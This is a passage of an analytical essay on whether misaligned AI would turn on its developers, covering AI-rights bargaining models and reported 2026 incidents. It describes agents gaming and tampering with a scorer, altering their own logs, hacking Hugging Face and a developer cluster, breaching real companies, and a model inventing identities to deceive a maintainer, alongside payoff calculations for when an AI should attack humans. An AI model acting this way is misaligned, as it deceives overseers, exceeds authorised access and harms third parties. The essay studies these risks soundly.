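Salib and Goldstein look for legal changes that would make peace the better choice for both sides. One candidate is a right not to be deleted or given new goals, though the owner could still make the AI work. In their example, this right raises what an obedient AI gets to 1,500 and lowers what humans get from exploiting it to 3,500. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and humans get more by exploiting it than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if humans treated the AI more generously, by leaving it alone, it would attack them to get 5,000.

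The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would no longer want the arrangement, and no version of the right would keep the peace. Even where a suitable version exists, humans lose whatever the right gives the AI, and the AI has reason to expect them to repeal it when that loss becomes large.

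They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A contract not to fight wouldn't work, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time, by making either side pay if it cheated. Both sides gain from each exchange, and an attack would end all future exchanges. In the model, each side gains 3 per exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

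That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needs more rounds to be the better choice, but this is true only if the discount is small. If it is large, no number of extra rounds is enough. Suppose an AI faces a 0.1% risk of replacement after each exchange. Even if it plans to trade forever, it can expect only about 3,000 in total, so it does better to attack for 5,000. It should prefer trade only if the risk is below about 0.06%. The numbers are illustrative, and if each exchange were worth 30, that threshold would be ten times higher. A right to sue over deliberate destruction would reduce the risk, provided the AI trusted the courts to uphold it.

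Trade also leaves the problem of trust unsolved. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when peace is worth more than 5,000 to each side, the two are in a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between states. A side that expects an attack should still attack. Larger gains from trade reduce the trust required, which makes peace more stable but never certain. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If peace is worth 10,000, it can tolerate a chance of up to about 83%.

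An AI must also want something that people can supply for a long time. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if AIs become better at every job, because people would give up less valuable work to do them. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would give up $500 of work, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. An AI with very valuable uses for its time might hire people for the same reason. But an AI, unlike Alice, might be able to seize people's resources and use them to make copies of itself. If people use energy or land that an AI could put to better use, it might gain more by removing them than by employing them, and Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would then no longer protect anyone.

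The evidence offered that trade prevents violence comes from relations between human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they come from groups with similar abilities, neither of which could easily do without the other's labour. Nobody knows whether AIs and people would be in that position for long.

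The most serious objection to giving AIs rights is that it would make them stronger. A system that can own property could buy computing power, political influence or weapons, and attack when victory was assured. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. But a system planning a treacherous turn wants delay, which in the earlier example raised its chance of success from 10% to 70%. To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons and political influence, and people might build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. The legal duties would bind an AI only while it had reason to fear the courts. The threat to the chip supply could deter it for longer, because the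 supply would be damaged even if the AI won.

Salib and Goldstein's case for rights therefore depends on their claim that conflict is the default. If developers can keep a system reliably under control, giving it rights means giving up some of that control for little in return. Salib and Goldstein nevertheless favour granting rights early, because the sacrifice would show good faith to stronger systems that come later. They expect people to withdraw the rights if some AI does something frightening. Withdrawal would work if the first frightening act failed, as it probably would with an impatient system, but a patient system might give no such warning.

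### Whether either side would keep a deal

Without any change in the law, a company could offer a system computing time, or a promise to keep a copy and run it again one day, in return for honest work and a truthful account of its objectives. The offer has to be worth more to the system than trying to defect. Suppose successful defection is worth 1 to the system and failure is worth 0. A system with a 10% chance of success that must act now or never would accept anything worth more than 0.1. If it could wait, with an even chance of surviving until its chance of success reached 70%, the offer would have to be worth more than 0.35. Once it had reached that point, the offer would have to be worth more than 0.7. The offer can be smallest when the system is weak, which is also when the developer sees least need to make one.

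The system has good reason to doubt the offer. If it reveals that its objectives conflict with the developer's, the developer learns what to train away. Salib and Goldstein note that the law currently allows owners to break any promise they make to an AI. Developers also test models with invented situations, so a system might suspect that the offer is another test. A developer could build some trust by keeping its promises to earlier, weaker models in ways that later models could check. It could also give an outside trustee whatever it had promised the system, which would make the promise harder to break.

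The developer has no better reason to trust the system. A system could confess to a harmless oddity while hiding a dangerous objective, and the developer has no reliable way to tell whether the confession is complete. A weak system also can't guarantee that it will keep a deal once it becomes stronger. If its chance of success later rises to 70% and the deal is worth only 0.4 to it, it will gain by breaking the deal, even if it was sincere at the start. The developer would have to keep raising its offer or keep the system from becoming that strong. Deals are therefore more promising as a way to get information and honest work from weak systems than as a way to stop strong ones from turning against the developer.

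## What AI systems have done against their developers' wishes

In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations since April. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that a model it was testing had invented identities to trick a programmer. Nobody had staged these events to see whether a model would misbehave, and they affected real people, so they are better evidence on premises 1 and 2 than the games and simulations described earlier.

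How much these incidents support those premises depends on what the systems were trying to achieve. A system might be finishing its assigned task by forbidden means, protecting its own values or survival, or pursuing a lasting aim against its developer. Any of these motives could lead to the same break-in, so investigators rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. This text can reveal a good deal, but it may leave out some of what influenced the model.

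### A staged test of loyalty

Anthropic had already tested models for disloyalty in invented situations. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes the company's 2025 post on "agentic misalignment", its term for a model independently and intentionally choosing a harmful action, much as a trusted employee might turn against an employer. Anthropic gave models from several companies considerable autonomy and obstructed their goals. Models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to take harmful actions such as blackmail and corporate spying, and in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to a death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

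In the blackmail scenario, the model faced a threat and had a chance to prevent it. This is closer to a system protecting its own objectives than anything in the 2026 incidents, but it is also easier to explain away. Giving a model a threat and some means of leverage sets up a familiar story, and models learn from many such stories in pre-training. A model could complete the story without having any stable objective that would lead it to do the same elsewhere. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. The experiment shows that ordinary commercial models can produce a plan to betray the organisation they work for, but it is weak evidence that they are disposed to do so.

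### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. In each task, an agent (a running copy of a model equipped with tools) has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, many of them for days at a time. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

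Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 8 July, an agent that was stuck on its task left a request for help in a software service the agents shared. Other agents found it and replied, and within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Early the next day, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

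The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and wrote. These were far too many for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR warns that these agents were often unreliable, and that it would have been difficult to tell if the model was misleading the investigators. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

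### What the agents were after

METR used software to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Many had more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 were seeking information about the scorer (the program that would grade their work) or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. A broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure was recorded for 66, and 21 were trying to help their peers. When the software assigned each agent one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

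OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters because stealing an answer helps an agent cheat on only one task, but an agent that learns to fool the scorer can cheat on all of them and make the developer's tests of its models less reliable. In both accounts, however, the agents were trying to finish an assigned task by forbidden means. METR's list of motives does not include avoiding shutdown or resisting retraining.

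The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a shortcut that gave them the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag and reject any obtained by a shortcut. They spent the following days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Whether defection seems worthwhile to a system depends on its own estimate of its chances, and here hundreds of agents acted on the same mistaken belief. A developer therefore can't assume that a system won't turn against it just because the system would gain nothing by doing so.

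### What the agents knew

In METR's transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found none that took hacking Hugging Face to be part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts contradict Fortune (2026), which wrote in late July, a month before they became available, that the models might not even have thought of their work as cheating. The magazine also quoted a Hugging Face employee, who had helped to write the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

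The employee's remark may still be right about intent, since some agents did hold back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another found it could delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the message board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). METR found that such scruples rarely changed what agents did. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

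None of the agents told a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six that considered reporting the others. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

The agents were much more willing to deceive machines than people. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in altering parts of them, although METR saw only small tests. They wrote openly that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's technical account of the incident likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The clearest cases METR found of agents deceiving people involved outsiders. For example, one agent gave malicious code an innocent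 description before submitting it to Hugging Face. METR admits that its search could have missed stronger examples. But the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their chains of thought, so they had little reason to disguise their motives there.

### Working for the collective

Most of the agents' conduct is consistent with a system too determined to pass a test, but their willingness to fail the test for one another is harder to explain that way. Several of the group's experiments required an agent to risk crashing its own run or ruining its own result so that the others could learn something. Agents recruited others that had little computing budget left for these experiments, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them, and some of those that agreed expected to gain nothing.

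Their reasoning resembled the comparison of payoffs in Shulman's argument. Agents that had seen their flag by illegitimate means called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did next. One poisoned agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after reasoning that its own utility might already be near zero. Cooperation and failure are worth the same to such an agent, so the threshold for defecting falls to zero. Impossible tasks seem to have put many agents in this position. Only 22% of ExploitGym's tasks were unsolved, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Another agent, which still expected to pass, removed the tampering it had planned before submitting its work, because it estimated that the tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a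 risk of perhaps more than 20%.

An agent volunteering to crash itself is some evidence against the simplest version of Omohundro's drives, in which almost any capable system resists being switched off. But an agent loses little by stopping if others will carry on its work, just as a system loses little if its successor will inherit its objectives. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a far larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents. When a developer runs thousands of copies at once, self-preservation in a single copy may be the wrong thing to look for.

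OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its chain of thought that the work had started as a hacking challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this kind of accumulation, and here it was observed in trained language models. However, the accumulation served a narrow end, since nearly all the group's large projects were ways to get past the scorer. It is better evidence that agents will gather general-purpose resources when a task is hard than that they value power for some distant purpose.

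Between 13 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. This was the most direct action against the developer in the incident, and the one least is known about. OpenAI describes all the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so nobody outside OpenAI has published an account of why the agents sought access to the cluster.

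OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the shared service, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents' activity brought down that service on 4 July, and the repairs accidentally erased the messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents rebuilt the board the next day. OpenAI never lost the ability to switch the agents off, but for about eleven days it did not know that it needed to, and it began to stop the runs on 19 July, after another alert.

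### How training contributed

The models had behaved similarly in training. OpenAI reviewed millions of records and found that the models had been gaming their tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. This sort of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

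The message boards may have had a different cause. OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks through a collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised from this and learned to look for other agents even without the tool. In rare cases, the improvised contact helped them during training and was reinforced. Severe cases, in which agents shared data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply during the same run.

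This closely resembles the agent that learned to collect keys as well as open chests. Helping other agents was useful in some training tasks, so a model would have earned much the same reward whether it valued helping as a means or for its own sake. When the circumstances changed, agents helped each other even when this lowered their own scores. Thorstad expected such errors to become rarer and smaller with wider training. But the Hugging Face incident involved some of the most capable systems of its time, and OpenAI's records show unwanted behaviour growing during training. Even so, the error was far from an objective that would lead a system to disempower people, so Thorstad's main point still holds.

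Premise 1 has better support than it did before July 2026, because OpenAI, a leading developer, has traced unwanted dispositions in a capable model to rewards it gave unintentionally. But OpenAI was investigating its own product, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for independent investigators to examine that question and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

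The disposition also depends heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. This suggests that the model has no deeply held aim to attack, but the test would give the same result for a model that pursues such an aim only when its instructions leave room for it.

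### Claude and the real internet

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, versions of the company's model Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests had left it connected. Claude's task was to break into another machine and find a flag, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look.

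The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. The third, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise.

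Defection has to be knowing, so the research model's break-in was an accident. What Mythos 5 did was probably an accident too, although its belief that it was in a test conveniently allowed it to carry on. Anthropic grants that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better.

Opus 4.7's conduct is harder to excuse because a false belief does not fully explain it. Anthropic concludes that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and that models that knew the system was real carried on because they assumed this was part of the challenge. But the company's more detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, as far as Anthropic describes them, the agents knew they were attacking a real company and continued anyway. They were still looking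 for the flag, so they too were pursuing a task by forbidden means.

Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It is cautiously optimistic because only the newest model stopped on its own, but it warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. The rate of six runs in 141,006 is also a poor estimate of how often a model would misbehave. Few of the other runs are likely to have given Claude both an open connection and a real company that looked like its target, so they may be weak evidence of what it would have done in that situation.

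### A model that deceived people

AISI's case is the most serious challenge to the reassuring idea that models deceive only machines. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and the developers' filters against dangerous hacking were off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI said that its model had used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited, as eSecurity Planet reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

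In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for using the accounts it had set up, which later agents found and used.

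AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task, without being told to deceive anyone. The institute had not told it to avoid deception either, because it assumed a model with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Those runs resemble the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but the mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

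AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agent knew that its victims were real. The deception was a legitimate move in a game if the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. If it knew that he was a real person, it deceived someone to finish a test, and edited the evidence when he became suspicious. AISI's account doesn't suggest in either case that the agent was protecting itself or working towards something that would outlast the challenge. Mythos 5 nevertheless edited the record and planned a new identity without instruction, both of which a system with a hidden, lasting aim would need to do.

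### Overreach or early defection

All the 2026 incidents therefore fall mainly into the first category, in which a system finishes its assigned task by forbidden means. People disagree about how worrying that is. On one reading, the agents were like an overzealous contractor who breaks into a neighbour's shed to finish a job on time. They had difficult or impossible tasks, fewer safeguards than usual and, at Anthropic, false information about where they were. All of them were in hacking tests, where the task is to attack systems. Better instructions sharply reduced the behaviour in OpenAI's experiments. The agents that did most to cheat the scorer also left long explanations of what they were doing, which suggests they were not conspiring.

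The other reading starts from OpenAI's purpose in running ExploitGym, which was to learn what its models could do. Agents that tampered with records and planned to fool the scorer were trying to make the result false, and they knew that OpenAI had not authorised their methods. This counts as defection if obtaining a pass was the agents' own objective. It seems to have been, since OpenAI had no use for a pass obtained by fraud.

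The second reading is right about the kind of behaviour, and the first is right about its scale. The agents at OpenAI did defect, in that they knowingly worked against their developer's purpose to pursue a goal that training had given them by mistake. Premise 2 is therefore true of some existing systems when the stakes are small. The incidents do not show a system that would turn on its developer to keep its objectives or gain lasting power. The agents' willingness to crash their own runs is weak evidence against such a motive. Their failure to report anything to humans is not evidence for it, since they seem hardly to have thought of doing so.

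A patient system waiting for better odds would avoid the kind of conspicuous attack that exposed the agents in July. The incidents are therefore good evidence about impatient systems but almost no evidence about whether patient ones exist. OpenAI calls the affair a "warning shot". In terms of the earlier calculation, the warning did little harm, because the agents acted while a developer could still stop them, and the company learned where its training had gone wrong.

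The agents' narrow motives are less reassuring when the task is larger. An agent that steals credentials to capture a flag in a hacking test has no further use for them once it has passed. A government that raced to build an advanced AI would give it larger tasks, such as keeping the country ahead of its rivals. That task has no end date, almost any resource would help with it, and a system could easily conclude that its overseers' restrictions stood in the way. A system with the disposition that OpenAI found in its research model would become dangerous if it pursued that task the way the agents pursued theirs, even without a secret aim of its own.

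## What happens to the developer's advantage if the system is misaligned

A model that cheats on a hacking test does its developer little harm. Governments that want to win an AI race have a much more powerful system in mind, one that would let its owner dominate every other state. Premise 3 is that such a system could also defeat its owner, and premise 4 is that the system would then hold the advantage.

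### From beating the rival to beating the developer

Katzke and Futerman argue that Premise 3 follows almost directly from what racers believe, because a system that could overwhelm any great power could overwhelm the one that built it. By then, rivals might have advanced AI of their own and could join forces, so the system would need to beat more than today's armies. If it could defeat all of them together, its developer alone should be an easier target. Nuclear weapons never posed this problem because they do nothing unless people launch them, whereas a superintelligence could act on its own, which is much of its military appeal.

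The argument works if the power belongs to the system itself. But when someone claims that the United States could defeat China with superintelligence, they mean the AI together with American missiles, factories and power stations. If strength could be measured with a single number, and two rival states each had a strength of 100 without AI, a system that added 50 to one of them would give it an advantage of 150 to 100, but would be only half as strong as its developer. If dominance requires a margin of three to one, the system has to add 200, which makes it twice as strong as everything else the developer has. The more decisive the advantage that racers promise, the harder it is for them to deny that the system could overpower its developer. They can deny it more easily if the developer is already far ahead, because a state that began with twice its rival's strength could reach three to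 one with a system half as strong as itself.

Real strength isn't simply additive. An AI that makes missiles three times as accurate is no use without missiles, so if it defected and left them behind, it would lose most of the power it had given its developer. But it may be much better placed to attack the developer than the rival. To beat the rival, it would have to break into the rival's networks and disable an army. It may already be running the developer's networks, and might only need to control the computers that pass orders to the developer's army.

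### Where the power lies

A program that only finds submarines in sonar recordings has no aims that could lead it to defect. Katzke and Futerman accept that superhuman but narrow programs might together bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI. For military dominance, however, they expect developers to build agents that pursue goals on their own. People coordinating a hundred separate tools act slowly, and a state that wants a decisive advantage has to act before its rivals can respond.

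A developer might instead use a general system to design narrow ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that general AI could speed up progress in narrow military AI by speeding up science as a whole. If the general system later defected, the developer would still have the narrow systems, but could trust them only if its engineers understood the designs well enough to rule out a hidden flaw.

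The power might also be spread over many systems. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), describes several AIs with different goals, none of which can control or destroy the others. One might protect people from another to stop its competitor from growing stronger. A developer could try to create such a balance by having models from different companies check each other. Thousands of copies of the same model wouldn't create one, because they share whatever objectives training gave them and may join forces, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Even a real balance might do little for a developer that controlled none of the systems.

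Large AI systems also depend on power stations, cooling and people who repair machines. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player, though the estimate is rough and old. A developer that can cut the electricity can stop a system far cleverer than itself, as long as the developer knows it should and the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

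To use a whole country's resources, a system would also need many people to cooperate. Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even if an AGI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of details of production and training, many of which they would disagree about. He offers this as a reason a state with AGI would not quickly dominate others. It is also a reason an AGI would not quickly dominate the state, because anyone whose work it needed could refuse or raise the alarm.

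### How the developer gives up its hold

These protections weaken as the developer hands work over to the system. In research, the system might at first write code that engineers check, and later design its own successor with methods that none of them could reproduce. While people can still do the work themselves, the developer loses little by deleting a system it suspects is misaligned. Once they can't, deleting it would halt the whole programme and might give the rival the lead. The developer might then wait for proof before deleting the system, and a careful system would avoid providing any.

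Handing over security is at least as dangerous. An AI that repairs holes in the developer's networks faster than people can will probably end up managing the logs and alarms as well. If it later breaks the rules, the developer has to rely on it to report what it did. Military officers can refuse an order to fire on their own government, but autonomous weapons under the AI's command will reject such an order only if their designers built in that ability and the AI hasn't changed the design.

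Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition could lead people to transfer power to AI systems gradually, even if each system does what its user intends. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and people may eventually have little influence over their own institutions. A patient misaligned system could therefore gain power without a revolt, just by accepting each new responsibility it is given.

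A racing state would be especially keen to remove the delays that Fearon describes. Keeping people involved at every step preserves the state's veto over the system but gives rivals time to respond. If the state automates its factories and chain of command, it may gain an advantage before anyone can stop it, but the system can then operate without the state's cooperation. A state may therefore have to give up much of its control over the system to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

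Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argues more broadly in his essay *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will give people less power and absorb more. This describes well a developer that hands over research, then security, then weapons to its AI. But the developer partly chooses how autonomous the system is, and a very intelligent system with no access to weapons or its own source code would absorb much less power.

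### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT. Several international security researchers think this idea is wrong, or at least much less certain than those racing to build AGI assume.

Fearon bases his case on nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. To escape this kind of deterrence, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

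A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it in full. If the plan had a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them would work would be only about 37%. The enemy could lower that chance further by using decoys or moving its missile submarines into large inland lakes. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a state from smuggling bombs into its enemy's cities.

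Fearon thinks that we can no longer have a useful discussion of policy if we allow a superintelligence any power consistent with the laws of physics, including the power to get round each of these obstacles. He adds that racing for such powers would not make much sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Katzke and Futerman warn about coups for the same reason.

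Other sceptics emphasise how long it takes to turn an invention into power. Wu points out that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test a bomb until 1945, and did not gain control of the world even then. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly, because strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Slow progress in robotics would limit how fast factories could make them.

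Jacob Stokes wrote the 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), he argues that reaching AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, since a state would still have to turn it into economic growth, political influence and military advantage. Stokes includes loss of control among the five ways AGI could change the balance of power, so on his account AGI could weaken the state that develops it. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* goes further and claims that AI has no threshold at which anyone gains a decisive advantage. It predicts that the economic benefits will go to whoever spreads AI through its industries first.

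Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more open to the possibility of a decisive advantage. They divide AI progress into capability levels and suggest that dominance may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas racers seem to think that at some point a one-level lead will be enough. A leader would find it hard to get that far ahead, since rivals could steal its model, train their own models on its outputs or sabotage its data centres. They rate the security of today's AI companies at two or three on a scale where five means that a company can keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A stolen model would keep any misaligned objectives, so theft could close the gap between two states and leave both with the same dangerous system.

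AI systems that rapidly improve their successors might give a state a wide lead before rivals could react. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state has a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and that such rapid progress makes keeping control less likely.

If the sceptics are right, the system gives its developer a smaller advantage and poses less danger. In the earlier example, a system that adds only 50 to its developer's strength doesn't make the developer dominant and can't defeat it by force. Losing the race also matters less, because the winner can't dominate the others, who may catch up. A government can't consistently cite Fearon to dismiss the danger from its own system while promising a decisive advantage to justify the race.

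However, the danger to the developer may not shrink as much as its advantage does. In Fearon's argument, a weaker state is safe because it can destroy its enemy's cities. A developer can't use that threat against a system that has no cities and runs on computers in the developer's own cities. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI with agency of its own. He also allows that AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, and he is not sure what anyone could do in that case. A system that already advised those leaders every day would be in a better position to try this than a foreign one. The developer could therefore end up with a system that can't defeat a nuclear rival but can still do the developer enormous harm.

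### What the developer gains in each case

A developer's gain from a misaligned system depends on when the system defects, how far its objectives are from the ones the developer intended, and whether the defection succeeds. A gain lasts only if the developer would still have it after the system defected.

| Case | What the developer holds before | What the developer holds after |
|---|---|---|
| The system defects at once and succeeds | A new system it has barely used | At most what it had without AI, and possibly nothing |
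| The system serves well for years, then defects and succeeds | More revenue, better science and weapons, perhaps dominance | Whatever people can use without the system, if it lets them |
| The system is mildly misaligned and leaves people a share | Most of what it wanted | Possibly great wealth, but no lead it can count on |
| The system defects and the developer stops it | A lead and a system it trusts | Control and a warning, but a smaller lead or none |
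| The system sides with a rival | A lead | Less than if it had never built the system |

The developer gains least if the system defects at once, because the developer has paid for years of research and has had no time to sell anything or build new weapons. But the system may not gain a decisive advantage either. If it copies itself to rented servers and hides, the developer and its rival both keep their armies and economies. The balance between the two states stays much the same, though both now have to worry about the system. The developer also still knows how to build another system, though it would be reckless to do so before understanding what went wrong.

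A misaligned system that serves its developer well for years before defecting can still bring real benefits. Suppose it invents a vaccine, earns enough to pay for a generation of pensions and designs a fleet of drones. When it defects, it can't take back pension money that people have already spent. The vaccine will probably remain available if people know how to make it, but the system may take control of the drones if they run on its software. A misaligned system could therefore give a company ten years of high profits or get a government through a dangerous decade, but it could not give a government a permanent lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that serious misalignment might appear only in later, more powerful systems, so good behaviour by the first AGI would not show that its successors are safe.

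Some temporary gains make the eventual defection worse. Data centres that the developer buys with its new revenue give the system more computing power. If the developer uses the system to disarm its rival, the rival will still be disarmed when the system defects, and the developer will have lost one of the few powers that might have helped it fight the system.

A mildly misaligned system might still accept correction. If it wastes 2% of the research budget on a project nobody asked for, the developer keeps the benefit of the other 98% and can retrain it. In that case premise 4 is false, because the advantage stays with the developer. A system could instead take control and leave people a share of the economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people received a tenth of it, they would be ten times as rich. But the system could reduce that share at any time, and it would have no particular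 reason to favor the developer's citizens over the rival's, so the developer would not get the advantage it raced for.

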